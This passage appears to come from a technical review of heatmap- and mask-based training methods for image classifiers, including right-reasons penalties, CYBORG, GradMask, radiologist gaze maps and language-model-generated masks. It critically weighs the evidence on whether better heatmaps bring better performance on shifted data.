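This version of Decoy-MNIST is harder than the one Ross and colleagues used, because the shortcut fills half the image instead of a small corner square, and every pixel in that half reveals the label. That is why the right-reasons penalty, which almost completely solved the original task, reached only 46.2% here. An appendix lists even lower scores for it, but these match another method's scores in the main results, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. The combined methods score far higher either way, though they were helped by validation images that also had misleading shortcuts, which makes it easier to choose good settings.

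The gradients on Decoy-MNIST show why a clean map isn't enough. The median gradient over the irrelevant half was 0.0023 with the right-reasons penalty and 6.7 with the interval version, nearly 3,000 times larger, but the two networks had almost the same accuracy on the worst group. The right-reasons penalty also shrank the gradients over the digit, so the irrelevant half's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's, compared with 5% for the interval version. Each method fixed a different part of the problem, which probably explains why they worked so well together.

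On the plant images, the networks had to recognise diseased leaves without using the background. The main test replaced the background with a plain colour, but a second test added noise to the background. With a little noise, accuracy on the worst group was 66.1% for the right-reasons penalty and 67.2% for the combined worst-case method. With 30 times as much noise, accuracy fell to 34.8% and 50.8%. The theory predicts this, since a gradient penalty should work best near the training images.

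The differences on the skin-lesion images are less certain, because the right-reasons result had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across runs. These networks still used the shortcut, a coloured patch that appears only beside some of the harmless lesions. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patch, accuracy on those images fell from 98.5% to 81.6% for the interval version and from 99.0% to 62.2% for the worst-case version. Adding the right-reasons penalty to the interval version barely helped, as accuracy still fell from 99.6% to 82.5%. So training a model to ignore changes to a region doesn't guarantee that its predictions are independent of that region either.

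A last test used a pretrained ResNet-18 and photographs from six ImageNet classes, with masks for the irrelevant regions. Noise in those regions lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 87.5% with ordinary training and from 94.6% to 93.8% with the combined worst-case method. With the right-reasons penalty, accuracy on the original images was lower, at 88.3%, and noise reduced it to 82.2%, a drop only slightly smaller than with ordinary training.

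Changing the type of heatmap didn't remove the need for perturbations. On Decoy-MNIST, a penalty on integrated gradients gave an average accuracy of 26.7%, although integrated gradients can detect the steep sigmoid. Adding worst-case perturbations raised this to 80.5%. For a small vision transformer, supervising attention maps gave 19.0%, while worst-case perturbations alone gave 64.6%.

### Supervising the maps of both classes

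Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) point out in *Divisive Decisions* that researchers have also trained networks to show misleading heatmaps without losing accuracy. They suspect that supervising only the correct class's heatmap leaves the network too much freedom, so they supervise the wrong class's heatmap as well.

Their method extends *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021), which trains networks to tell real faces from computer-generated ones. Boyd and colleagues showed pairs of faces to 363 people online, asked which one was real or fake, and had them highlight the regions that supported their choice. Only the highlights from correct answers went into the human maps, which covered 1,821 training images.

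CYBORG uses class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. These weight each feature map by the final layer's parameters, so training doesn't need second-order gradients. The loss gives equal weight to classification and to the squared difference between the human map and the network's map, with both maps scaled from 0 to 1.

The test used 600,000 fake faces from six generators. Boyd and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the network ranks a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real face. Random guessing would score 0.5. CYBORG raised DenseNet-121's score on every generator, for example from 0.489 to 0.614 on StyleGAN3. It also did better overall than ordinary training on seven times as many images, although ordinary training on the larger dataset did slightly better on two generators.

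As a control, Boyd and colleagues replaced the human maps with automatic masks of the face. The masks helped less than the human maps, so the choice of region seems to have mattered. The researchers describe all six generators as new to the networks, but the training set included fakes from one of them, StyleGAN2.

Piland and colleagues' extension is based on the fact that a two-class decision depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose the correct class's map is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], with the face in the top-left cell, and the wrong class's map is [[2, 0], [0, −3]]. The first map highlights only the face. But subtracting the second gives [[0, 0], [0, 3]], so the correct class's lead comes entirely from the background cell. CYBORG's loss doesn't account for this because it includes only the first map.

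They tried three losses, each added to the usual classification loss:

- **Difference** trains the correct class's map minus the wrong class's map to match the human map.
- **Per-class** trains the correct class's map to match the human map, and the wrong class's map to match its inverse.
- **Contrast** trains the correct class's map to match the human map, and the wrong class's map to match the inverse of the correct class's map.

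The contrast loss gives the network more room to depart from the human marks. All the experiments used DenseNet-121 with ten runs per method. The three tasks were finding abnormal chest X-rays, detecting fake irises of a type left out of training, and detecting fake faces. The table shows AUROC, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Loss | Chest X-rays | Irises | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
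| CYBORG | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.602 ± 0.029 |
| Difference | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.770 ± 0.097 | 0.651 ± 0.041 |
| Per-class | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 0.752 ± 0.103 | 0.651 ± 0.023 |
| Contrast | 0.855 ± 0.002 | 0.790 ± 0.089 | 0.609 ± 0.029 |

All three losses performed slightly worse on chest X-rays, where the test images came from the same source as the training images. The difference and per-class losses helped with faces but not with irises. Their gains on faces came from the four StyleGAN generators, including the one in the training set. For StyleGAN2, the difference loss raised the score from 0.713 to 0.804, but for ProGAN it lowered it from 0.576 to 0.555.

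The contrast loss's gains of 0.004 and 0.007 on irises and faces are too small to support Piland and colleagues' conclusion that it improves generalisation. It beat CYBORG on all seven types of fake iris, but by no more than 0.006, which is well within the variation between runs.

They also tried the difference map on networks whose maps for the correct class were misleading. For faces, it highlighted the area around the eyes instead of the chin and hair. That is more plausible, but they didn't change those regions to check whether the networks relied on them. The difference map also comes from the last layer, so a cell over the eyes could still contain information from elsewhere in the picture.

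## Whether better heatmaps go with better performance on shifted data

If heatmap training works for the reason its supporters give, networks whose heatmaps move onto the marked evidence should also do better when a shortcut fails. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using several ways of training on masks. Some helped a lot on shifted data, but on chest X-rays the gains were only weakly related to how good the heatmaps looked.

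### Three tasks with a reversed shortcut

The simplest task is to tell whether an artificial image has one cross or two. Each image also has a small box in a bottom corner. In the 500 training images, the box is on the right when there are two crosses and on the left when there is one. The test images swap the corners, so a network that uses only the box's position gets every training image right and every test image wrong.

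The other two tasks use real chest X-rays. In the hospital task, the network is trained to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two imaging centres. In training, 90% of the sick patients come from one centre, while in the test 90% come from the other. Healthy patients follow the opposite pattern. The mask is a circle that excludes the image's edges, because networks trained on these collections had often highlighted the patient's shoulder.

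The view task has a similar design, but the network is trained to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut is whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks are boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC quoted for CYBORG. On the X-rays, AUC is the chance that the network scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the network tends to score healthy patients higher than sick ones, which here suggests that it relies on the shortcut.

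A network that used only the beam's direction would score about 0.10 on the view test if healthy patients are split 90 to 10 the other way. It would rank a pair correctly only when both patients went against the test pattern, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs. In another 18% of pairs, both patients have the same view, and each of these ties counts as half.

### Heatmap losses and their rivals

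All the networks were ResNet-18s. Two of the methods train a heatmap. One is the right-reasons loss, and the other is GradMask, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier. Write M for the mask, x for the image and y₀ and y₁ for the two class scores:

GradMask loss = ‖ (1 − M) × ∂|y₁ − y₀| / ∂x ‖

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of the vector between them. Like the right-reasons loss, GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, but it takes the gradient of the gap between the class scores instead of the log probabilities. With two classes, the right-reasons gradient equals the gradient of the gap times 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of one class. It is therefore zero when p is 0.5, even if the network is sensitive to the background, whereas GradMask still penalises that sensitivity.

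The other three methods use a copy of the image in which the pixels outside the mask are randomly reshuffled each time. Masked training trains the model on these copies and then tests it on intact images.

Activation-difference training puts both the intact image and the shuffled copy through the network and penalises the distance between their activations near the end:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × ‖ activations(shuffled copy) − activations(intact image) ‖

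If the activations are (3, 1) for the intact image and (3, 4) for the copy, the distance is 3, and all of it comes from the second number. Training can lower the distance by making that number not depend on the background, although shrinking the number would also lower it.

The adversarial method has the same aim. A second network is trained to predict from the first network's activations whether an image was shuffled, and the first network is trained to make those predictions wrong.

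To score the heatmaps, Viviano and colleagues took the size of the input gradient at each pixel and blurred the result slightly. They kept the highest-valued pixels, as many as the mask contained, and calculated their IoU with the mask. They tuned every method on validation images with the same reversed shortcut as the test images, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

### AUC and IoU side by side

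On the crosses, ordinary training scored an AUC of 0. Every other method did better, although the two heatmap losses trained unstably and never reached the best scores. Across all runs, higher IoU went with higher AUC. Even here, masked training was an exception, because it solved the task but its heatmaps didn't move away from the box.

The X-ray results are averages over ten runs:

| Training | Hospital AUC | Hospital IoU | View AUC | View IoU |
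|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Right-reasons loss | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

In the view task, GradMask had the best heatmaps but did no better than guessing. Masked training had the worst heatmaps, yet its AUC was 0.36 higher than that of ordinary training. Activation-difference training had the largest gain in AUC, slightly ahead of the adversarial method, but its IoU barely changed. Across the six methods, the rank correlation between AUC and IoU was close to 0.

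Viviano and colleagues concluded that heatmaps may not be a valid way to tell whether a network has learned a shortcut, but their results on the hospital task are less clear-cut. The three methods with the highest AUC also had the highest IoU, and the rank correlation between the two measures across the six methods was 0.71. However, six methods is a very small sample, and masked training beat ordinary training on IoU by only 0.01. When Viviano and colleagues plotted the individual runs, they found no positive correlation on either X-ray task.

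### How much the X-ray results show

The masked-training result in the view task may not be the paradox it appears to be. An AUC of 0.5 requires no ability to recognise pneumonia, so a network can rise from 0.20 to about 0.5 just by no longer using the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues also trained networks on data in which view and pneumonia were unrelated. Ordinary training then scored 0.76 and masked training scored 0.50, so masked training had failed to learn the task even without a shortcut. Its poor heatmaps may therefore have reflected quite accurately how little the network had learned.

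One possible reason for the failure is that healthy X-rays have no boxes. If the software shuffled the two classes differently, the shuffling would reveal the label during training.

Activation-difference training is a better counterexample. Its AUC of 0.68 is well above guessing, so the network had learned something about pneumonia, but its heatmaps barely showed it. The method did hurt performance when the training data had no shortcut, scoring only 0.60, while GradMask scored 0.75, almost the same as ordinary training.

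The right-reasons row is weak evidence either way. In the view task, it matches ordinary training almost exactly on both measures, as if the penalty had no effect. The search for λ stopped at 10, which may have been too low for a loss based on squared gradients.

The masks were also coarse, especially in the hospital task. If a mask covers a fraction f of the image, a heatmap that picks pixels at random has an expected IoU of about f/(2 − f). A circle that just touches the edges of the picture covers 79% of it, so random pixels would score 0.65, above the 0.59 for ordinary training. A network's whole heatmap could also fall inside such a circle while the network still relied on the contrast or brightness typical of one hospital. Viviano and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a particular location.

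The heatmaps may have been inaccurate. They were input gradients, not Grad-CAM maps, and a gradient shows only the effect of tiny changes to the input. If reliance on the right evidence had a correlation of 0.8 with AUC but only 0.2 with IoU, the correlation between IoU and AUC would be just 0.16, provided the heatmaps' errors were otherwise unrelated to AUC. Ying and colleagues' results with VisFIS fit this explanation, since plausibility correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were faithful.

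So the lack of improvement in the heatmaps doesn't show that the model stayed the same. The AUC results show that activation-difference training changed the network a great deal. The IoU, which compared one kind of heatmap with one kind of mask, did not reflect that change. This is bad news for anyone using such heatmaps to check a network, but it doesn't mean that training on masks is useless.

It also doesn't show why the masks helped. Viviano and colleagues reversed the shortcut by choosing different patients for the test, which is a proper shift, but they didn't change the background of individual X-rays. They also didn't try masks in random places, and shuffling random patches might have weakened the shortcut too.

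### Training on clicks

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022), one kind of heatmap indicated that training had changed a network, and another indicated that it had not. The paper used human maps for nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures, collected through a game in which a person reveals parts of a picture until a network recognises it.

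They first compared the human maps with the input gradients of 84 existing networks. Among the more accurate networks, higher accuracy went with worse agreement. The best match, DenseNet-121, reached 38% of the agreement between people, while a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy reached 22%. Half of the 84 networks matched the human maps no better than a single average map used for every picture. These results suggest that networks don't need human-like heatmaps for high accuracy on ordinary test images, though some of that accuracy may come from shortcuts.

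Fel and colleagues' training method, the neural harmonizer, penalises the difference between the human map and the input gradient at several levels of blur. For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. But the gain in agreement did not appear when they made a different heatmap by combining the attention weights of all the layers. That heatmap's correlation with the human maps was 0.393 for the original network and 0.38 for the retrained one.

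In a behavioural test, Fel and colleagues asked people and networks whether a picture contained an animal, showing them only the parts that human maps marked as most important, against scrambled noise. As more of the picture became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the original's, although nobody had trained it to do this.

That test replaces the background with noise rather than a misleading scene, so it doesn't show what happens when a shortcut fails. The study also had no version trained on the wrong human maps. The single average map would have been an easy control to run, and a demanding one because it already matched people so well.

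### Medical tests since then

*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (May 2026), one of the larger recent studies, trained 224 networks across seven chest abnormalities, eight losses and four values of λ. As λ increased from 0.25 to 1, median accuracy stayed about level while the share of the whole heatmap inside the boxes rose. The test X-rays came from the same collection as the training ones, as in Faruqui and Dubey's newer study, so the level accuracy doesn't show whether better heatmaps would help on shifted data. The study also didn't include changed backgrounds or misplaced boxes.

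The heatmap results are also odd. The loss is 1 minus the share of the strongest half of the heatmap's pixels that falls inside the boxes, so giving the loss more weight should raise that share. The study reports the same share as a measure of quality, and it fell as the weight, λ, rose. As written, the loss counts pixels as either in the strongest half or not, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The software presumably used a smoother version, because the heatmaps did change.

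*Attention-guided classification and tumor localization of combined hepatocellular-cholangiocarcinoma* (2026) has the same limitation, because its results come from cross-validation, where the training and test slides come from the same pool. It trains attention maps on microscope slides of liver tumours. With this training, the number of slides of one tumour type that got less attention inside the tumour than outside dropped from six of 30 to none. F1, averaged over the classes, fell slightly from 0.880 to 0.872.

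Results on irises and faces are more favourable. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) develops the CYBORG loss and reports better generalisation and heatmaps closer to human ones. Ordinary training needed 2.4 times as much data to match it on irises and 6.1 times as much on chest X-rays. These ratios are a useful measure of the human maps' benefit, but they don't show whether the maps had to mark the right places to help.

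*VISER* (2026) gets closer to such a control by training with several kinds of human map and testing on types of fake iris left out of training. Eye-tracking maps improved detection over ordinary training, but hand-drawn annotations and segmentation masks didn't. Evidently the content of the map mattered, since a plausible target region alone wasn't enough.

Masks can help with shifted X-rays when researchers use them to train a model to outline the disease. In a comparison reported by Aniraj and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.455 on the worst group of patients, slightly worse than guessing, while the model trained to outline the disease reached 0.82. Their average AUCs were much closer, at 0.909 and 0.933, so a test on ordinary data would have shown little of the difference.

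### Natural images

Some of the best recent evidence for the argument comes from *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026), which reports gains in both heatmap agreement and accuracy on shifted data. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a segmentation model finds them in the image. The heatmap comes from AttnLRP, which traces the class score back through the network and divides it among the image patches. Training raises heatmap values on the listed features and lowers them elsewhere, while a third loss term keeps the network's predictions close to the original ones.

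They tuned pretrained networks on just 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The table gives percent accuracy for a vision transformer, including a version trained with outlines of the whole object:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5 | 16.1 | 35.1 |
| Object outlines | 80.3 | 24.1 | 41.7 |
| Listed features | 82.6 | 26.1 | 42.3 |

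ImageNet-A consists of photographs that standard ImageNet networks misclassify. ObjectNet shows objects against unusual backgrounds, but also in unusual poses and from unusual angles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

For the same network, the overlap between heatmap and object (IoU) rose from 62.9% to 68.2%. Accuracy also rose on the 500 classes left out of the tuning. Averaged over four networks, these classes gained 8.0 points on ImageNet-A and 6.5 on ObjectNet, about the same as the classes used in tuning. This is good support for premise 3, because the heatmap loss can't improve accuracy on new classes just by changing how the heatmap looks.

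But better heatmaps didn't mean larger gains. The IoU of DeiT, another transformer, improved more than twice as much as the first network's (from 60.5% to 72.9%), yet DeiT gained slightly less on ImageNet-A for the classes left out of tuning, 7.7 points against 8.2. Four networks are too few for this to be more than a hint.

Removing parts of the loss also gives mixed results. Without the term that lowers the heatmap outside the marked features, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 19.1%, so the term seems to matter there. (The 24.1% is slightly below the score in the table above.) On ObjectNet, where the backgrounds are known to differ, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. If the method worked mainly by making networks ignore the background, removing the term should have hurt accuracy most on ObjectNet.

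Elisha and colleagues didn't test random masks, and their tests on parts of the loss don't include tuning without any heatmap loss. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra training. The exact figures also need caution, because the paper gives the same transformer's ObjectNet score after tuning as 42.3% in one table and 54.3% in another.

Hundal and colleagues' study of CAMAL comes closer to controlling for mask quality. A CLIP-guided method was just as accurate as CAMAL with far worse heatmaps, though only on ordinary test images. They also trained agents to play four scenarios based on the video game Doom. The heatmaps again improved greatly, but the rise in the agents' scores wasn't statistically significant.

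A method can also improve heatmaps without training on them directly. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) uses boxes to control which parts of the image contribute evidence, and this improved bird localisation in four kinds of heatmap. This approach avoids training and testing on the same map. Even so, according to the paper, which includes a counterexample with misleading context, a heatmap concentrated on the object doesn't prove that the model relies on the object.

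### Measuring the map and the model separately

Among recent studies, Dembinsky and colleagues' comparison on pictures of clothing comes closest to repeating Viviano and colleagues' test. In that comparison, heatmap losses improved the heatmaps far more than they improved accuracy on shifted data, which included pictures with random backgrounds.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured, without a heatmap, how much each network relied on the clothing rather than the shortcut. They tested it on images with only the clothing visible and on images with only the shortcut visible, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A network that scores 70% on clothing alone and 40% on the shortcut alone gets +30, and one that depends mostly on the shortcut gets a negative number.

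Training on the clothing alone, called sufficiency, moved this difference in the right direction most reliably. The two heatmap losses had smaller and less consistent effects. These results are stronger evidence than the X-ray results did provide that heatmaps can improve more than reliance does, because this measure of reliance doesn't depend on the heatmap being accurate.

How much the heatmaps improved also depended on their type. Training with input gradients also improved other gradient-based heatmaps. Heatmaps from LIME, SHAP and another method that covers parts of the image improved less, and less consistently. As on Decoy MNIST, this suggests that part of the gain was only in how the trained type of heatmap looked.

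One network combined all four training methods, and its shortcut was a coloured square. Its accuracy on shifted data rose and it relied more on the clothing. Its heatmaps also moved onto the clothing, but they became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing pixels, once from most to least important and once from least to most, and comparing how soon the prediction changed. They think training moved the heatmaps further towards the clothing than it moved the network, so the heatmaps showed too little of the network's remaining reliance on the square.

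They didn't train on wrong masks either, but they propose it as future work. If a network learned to highlight an irrelevant region but still based its answers on the clothing, that would show directly how far a heatmap loss can change the heatmap without changing what the model relies on.

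## Where the masks come from and whether a region is the right thing to mark

Premise 4 is that the marked region holds the evidence the model should use. A mask may record where the object is, where a person looked, or what evidence justifies the label, and these can differ.

For an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, the outline of the object, the evidence for the diagnosis and the radiologist's gaze differ. The outline would mark only the heart. But doctors usually judge the heart's size by comparing its width with the width of the chest, so the evidence also includes the sides of the ribcage. The radiologist's eyes may rest briefly on the heart's borders and then move to the lungs. A loss based on the outline would penalise a network for using the width of the chest, which is part of the evidence.

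### Masks from radiologists' gaze

*Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2022) used eye-tracking data from five radiologists who dictated reports while reading chest X-rays. Eye trackers could in principle collect gaze during normal work, whereas the VQA-HAT maps required people to sharpen blurred images by hand.

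A radiologist looks over most of the X-ray, and one report can mention several abnormalities. To get a separate map for each, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used the timing of the dictation. For each sentence that mentions an abnormality, they kept the points where the radiologist's eyes rested, starting up to 1.5 seconds before the sentence and ending at the abnormality's last mention in it. They turned each point into a blurred spot and gave more weight to longer looks.

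Their network divides the X-ray into a 32×32 grid and gives every cell a probability p for each of ten abnormalities. It combines the cells like this:

probability for the whole image = 1 − Π (1 − p)

If two cells each have a probability of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For 1,724 training X-rays with gaze data, the loss trains the cells to match the gaze map. For another 187,519 X-rays, it uses only the image labels. A second branch of the network, the decoder, learns to reproduce the gaze map in finer detail.

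The researchers compared this with training on ellipses that radiologists had drawn around the abnormalities. IoU here is the overlap with those ellipses on test images:

| Training | AUC | IoU, all abnormalities | IoU, enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels only | 0.767 | 0.201 | 0.386 |
| With gaze | 0.765 | 0.256 | 0.379 |
| With drawn ellipses | 0.765 | 0.335 | 0.747 |

Gaze improved the maps on average but didn't help with enlarged hearts, for which the ellipses almost doubled the IoU. One explanation is that radiologists don't need to look over the whole heart to see that it is too big. The test also favours the ellipses, because it compares the maps with other ellipses. A low score for gaze therefore shows that it marks the object poorly, but it may still mark the right evidence.

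The IoU gains are weak evidence of what the classifier used. The maps came from the decoder in the networks trained with gaze or ellipses, and from the grid cells in the network trained on labels alone. The decoder learns to draw the marks and plays no part in the classification. All three networks had the same AUC on test X-rays from the same hospital as the training X-rays.

Training with ellipses on 15% of the annotated X-rays gave about the same IoU as training with gaze on all of them, so one X-ray with drawn ellipses was about as useful as seven with gaze. Gaze could still be worthwhile if it can be recorded during routine work with no extra effort.

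It matters a lot which part of the reading the gaze comes from. When Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used gaze from the whole reading, IoU fell to 0.194, no better than with labels alone. Lee, Go and colleagues (2026), in *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography*, measured the problem on 987 findings from the same collection. The radiologist had looked inside the marked area at least once in 99.5% of cases, but a typical reading included 114 separate looks, and the peak of the whole reading's gaze map was inside the marked area only 40.6% of the time. For a map of where that kind of abnormality usually occurs, made without any gaze data, the figure was 50.4%.

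Combining usual location, timing and words such as "left" raised this to 78.9%, and a small network that learned how to weight each look reached 82.5%. Both methods learned from ellipses drawn by hand on other patients' images, so using gaze still required some drawing. Lee and colleagues haven't yet trained an image classifier on the improved maps.

Radiologists also read the same picture differently. In *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five of them each read 41 chest X-rays, and the average correlation between their gaze paths was 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Follow My Eye*, tried to allow for this in the loss:

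heatmap loss = e / (2σ²) + log σ

Here e is the average squared difference between the heatmap and the gaze map, and the network learns σ during training. The loss is lowest when σ² = e, so a larger mismatch gets less weight. The weight is 12.5 when e = 0.04 and about 3 when e = 0.16. But a single σ covers the whole training set, so the loss can't give one reader's bad map less weight than another's good one.

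Wang and colleagues trained networks to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. With 1,000 training images, adding 100 gaze maps from two radiologists raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 61.6% to 64.9%. With 200 gaze maps, accuracy was only 61.7%, so the gain with 100 may be partly due to luck. Boxes drawn on 100 images gave 61.0%, and boxes on 200 gave 63.8%. Collecting gaze took 31 to 60% less time than drawing boxes, depending on how severe the arthritis was.

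Even a perfect gaze map wouldn't show why a region matters. In *GazeXPErT*, Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) recorded specialists searching for tumours on combined PET and CT scans, where PET shows which tissue is most active and CT shows the anatomy. They point out that an expert can look straight at a tumour and miss it, so the specialists had to press one key to select each suspicious spot and another to accept or reject it. Deciding whether a bright spot is cancer also means comparing the two scans, because healthy tissue can be bright too, and a gaze map of the spot leaves out that comparison.

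*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) supports treating gaze as a hint. It trains a vision-language model on written reasoning tied to places where people looked. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher when the model writing the reasoning could also add other places than when it could only choose among those.

### Masks from models that link images and text

Coarse boxes on a few images can be enough for some losses, but an expert still has to draw them. Several recent methods get the marks from another model instead. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use a large vision-language model to find and correct shortcuts in a small classifier:

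1. They train the classifier as usual and pick the training images on which it is most confident, since shortcuts tend to make a network confident.
2. They compute a heatmap for each image with DeepLIFT-SHAP, a relative of SHAP, and group its positive values into a few regions.
3. GPT-4o gets the image, the regions, the correct label and a short description of the class written by a person. It explains whether each region is relevant.
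4. A second prompt turns each explanation into a yes or no.
5. The regions judged irrelevant become the mask for the right-reasons loss, which penalises the classifier's gradients there.

In one test, the classifier had to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The researchers had added hospital tags to half of the healthy training images but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Of the images selected in step 1, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% of images picked at random. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the worst group rose by 16 points without lowering overall accuracy.

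GPT-4o can introduce errors into this pipeline by misjudging a region. On the knee images, 87% of the regions it flagged contained part of a tag. With GPT-5 the figure was 100%, and accuracy on the worst group then rose by 20 points. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini it was only 42%, yet the worst group still gained 9 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra training or from weaker gradients in general. Random regions would have been a useful control.

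The method also depends on the heatmap both to find a shortcut and to remove it. If the heatmap misses a shortcut, GPT-4o won't judge it. GPT-4o also gives each region a single judgment, so a region that covers both a tag and part of the knee can't be judged correctly. Such regions were common when Koebler and colleagues divided the images with SAM, a general segmentation model, and the gain on the worst group fell to 11 points.

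In a small study, 18 people with a data science background agreed with 88% of GPT-4o's choices of irrelevant regions. They also found the new heatmaps closer to what they expected in 86% of cases, a measure of plausibility.

*Learning to Look* skips the diagnosis and asks for the object directly. A model called WeCLIP+ receives the word "digit" and produces a map of where the digit is. The classifier's heatmap, S, then has to match that map, M, after scaling both so that their values add up to 1:

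heatmap loss = Σ S × log(S / M)

This loss penalizes highlights outside the marked region much more than gaps within it. Suppose M is split almost evenly between two cells of the digit, with 0.001 on a corner patch. A heatmap with all its weight on one of those cells has a loss of about 0.7, while one with half its weight on the patch has a loss of about 3.1. Training starts with this loss alone, for the first 13 of 30 passes through the data on Decoy MNIST, and then adds the classification loss.

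On Decoy MNIST, where a grey square gives away the digit, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 96.2%, compared with 99.0% for the right-reasons loss with hand-specified masks. But the prompt also listed things to treat as background, and for this dataset the list included "corner", "patch" and "corner patch", so whoever wrote it had to know about the shortcut. Without such a hint, the quality of the mask depends on the associations WeCLIP+ has learned. If it links the word "boat" with water, it may mark the water as well, and the classifier would learn to highlight both. *Learning to Look* acknowledges that the model making the maps may pass on its own biases.

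Elisha and colleagues' concept-guided fine-tuning marks specific features rather than the whole object. A language model lists the features for each class, and the researchers check each list by running a segmentation model on 30 example images. They drop features that the segmentation model finds too rarely and check that the marked areas overlap reasonably well with the object. This left 1,852 features for 500 classes. The mask for each training image is the combined area of all the features found in it.

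The loss has a part for the marked patches and a part for the rest, where r is a patch's value in the heatmap:

marked patches: average of −log r

other patches: average of −log(1 − r)

A marked patch with a value of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and one with a value of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. The network therefore has to highlight every listed feature, including ones it doesn't need.

A third part of the loss trains the network towards its own top answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the network classifies a newt as a scorpion because of the background, this part reinforces the mistake while the other two move the heatmap onto the newt. Surprisingly, using the correct labels instead gave lower accuracy on ImageNet-A, 21.4% compared with 24.1%.

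One vision transformer gained 10 points on ImageNet-A when trained with listed features and 8 when trained with outlines of the whole object, so most of the gain came from marking where the object was. In a separate comparison of heatmaps, training on Grad-CAM scored about two points lower than training on AttnLRP.

The language model's list creates a new risk because Elisha and colleagues want it to include useful context, such as a branch for a lorikeet or water for a duck. The language model can suggest water because ducks are usually on water, but the same association can make water a shortcut for the vision model. The pipeline doesn't distinguish context that will still be there in new pictures from context that won't.

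### A mask generator trained with the classifier

*From Attribution to Action* gets its masks from a small network, called the masker, rather than from people or language. Its method, ALIGN, trains the masker while the classifier is learning. The classifier trains alone during a warm-up, and then the two take turns training.

The masker tries to keep what the classifier needs and leave out the rest:

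d = (probability of the correct class with only the masked-in area visible) − (probability with only the rest visible)

masker loss = (d − 1)² + penalties for large or ragged masks

The classifier then trains on three loss terms: the usual classification loss, a cross-entropy loss between its Grad-CAM heatmap and the mask, and a term that encourages consistent predictions and heatmaps when two images are blended.

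The masker learns what is relevant only from the classifier, so it can mark a shortcut. Suppose that after the warm-up the classifier gives "boat" a probability of 0.95 whenever water is visible and 0.05 otherwise. A mask over the water gives d = 0.9 and a loss of 0.01, before the penalties. A mask over the boat gives d = −0.9 and a loss of 3.61. The masker will learn to mark the water, which the classifier already uses, and the classifier will then learn to highlight it.

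The paper claims that better masks lead to tighter generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse a model can do in a new setting. It compares three idealised models: one that uses the whole picture, one that uses exactly the object, and one that uses only part of the object. The main bound for squared error is:

change in average squared error ≤ 4 × |change in average output| + |change in average y²|

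Here y is the correct value. The argument assumes that:

- the mask cleanly separates the object from the background
- the object predicts the label in the same way in both settings
- outputs and correct values lie between −1 and 1
- the well-guided model ignores the background

A model that ignores the background should change its output less when only the background changes, so its bound should be tighter. A separate result shows that using only part of the object can't lower the best achievable error and may raise it. The ideal mask would therefore cover all the relevant features and nothing else.

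The bound is false as stated. Suppose y is always 0, and the model always outputs 0 in the old setting. In the new setting, it outputs 1 on half of the backgrounds and −1 on the other half. Its average output is still 0, so the bound allows no change in the error, but the error has gone from 0 to 1. The proof wrongly assumes that if the average output stays the same, the average of its square must too.

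A simple repair is to match each old picture with a new one that has the same object and label but a different background. The squared error can then change by at most 4 times the change in output for that pair, so it stays the same for a model that ignores the background. However, this requires the same mix of objects in both settings. It also assumes premise 2, because the argument doesn't show that matching a heatmap to a mask makes a model ignore the background.

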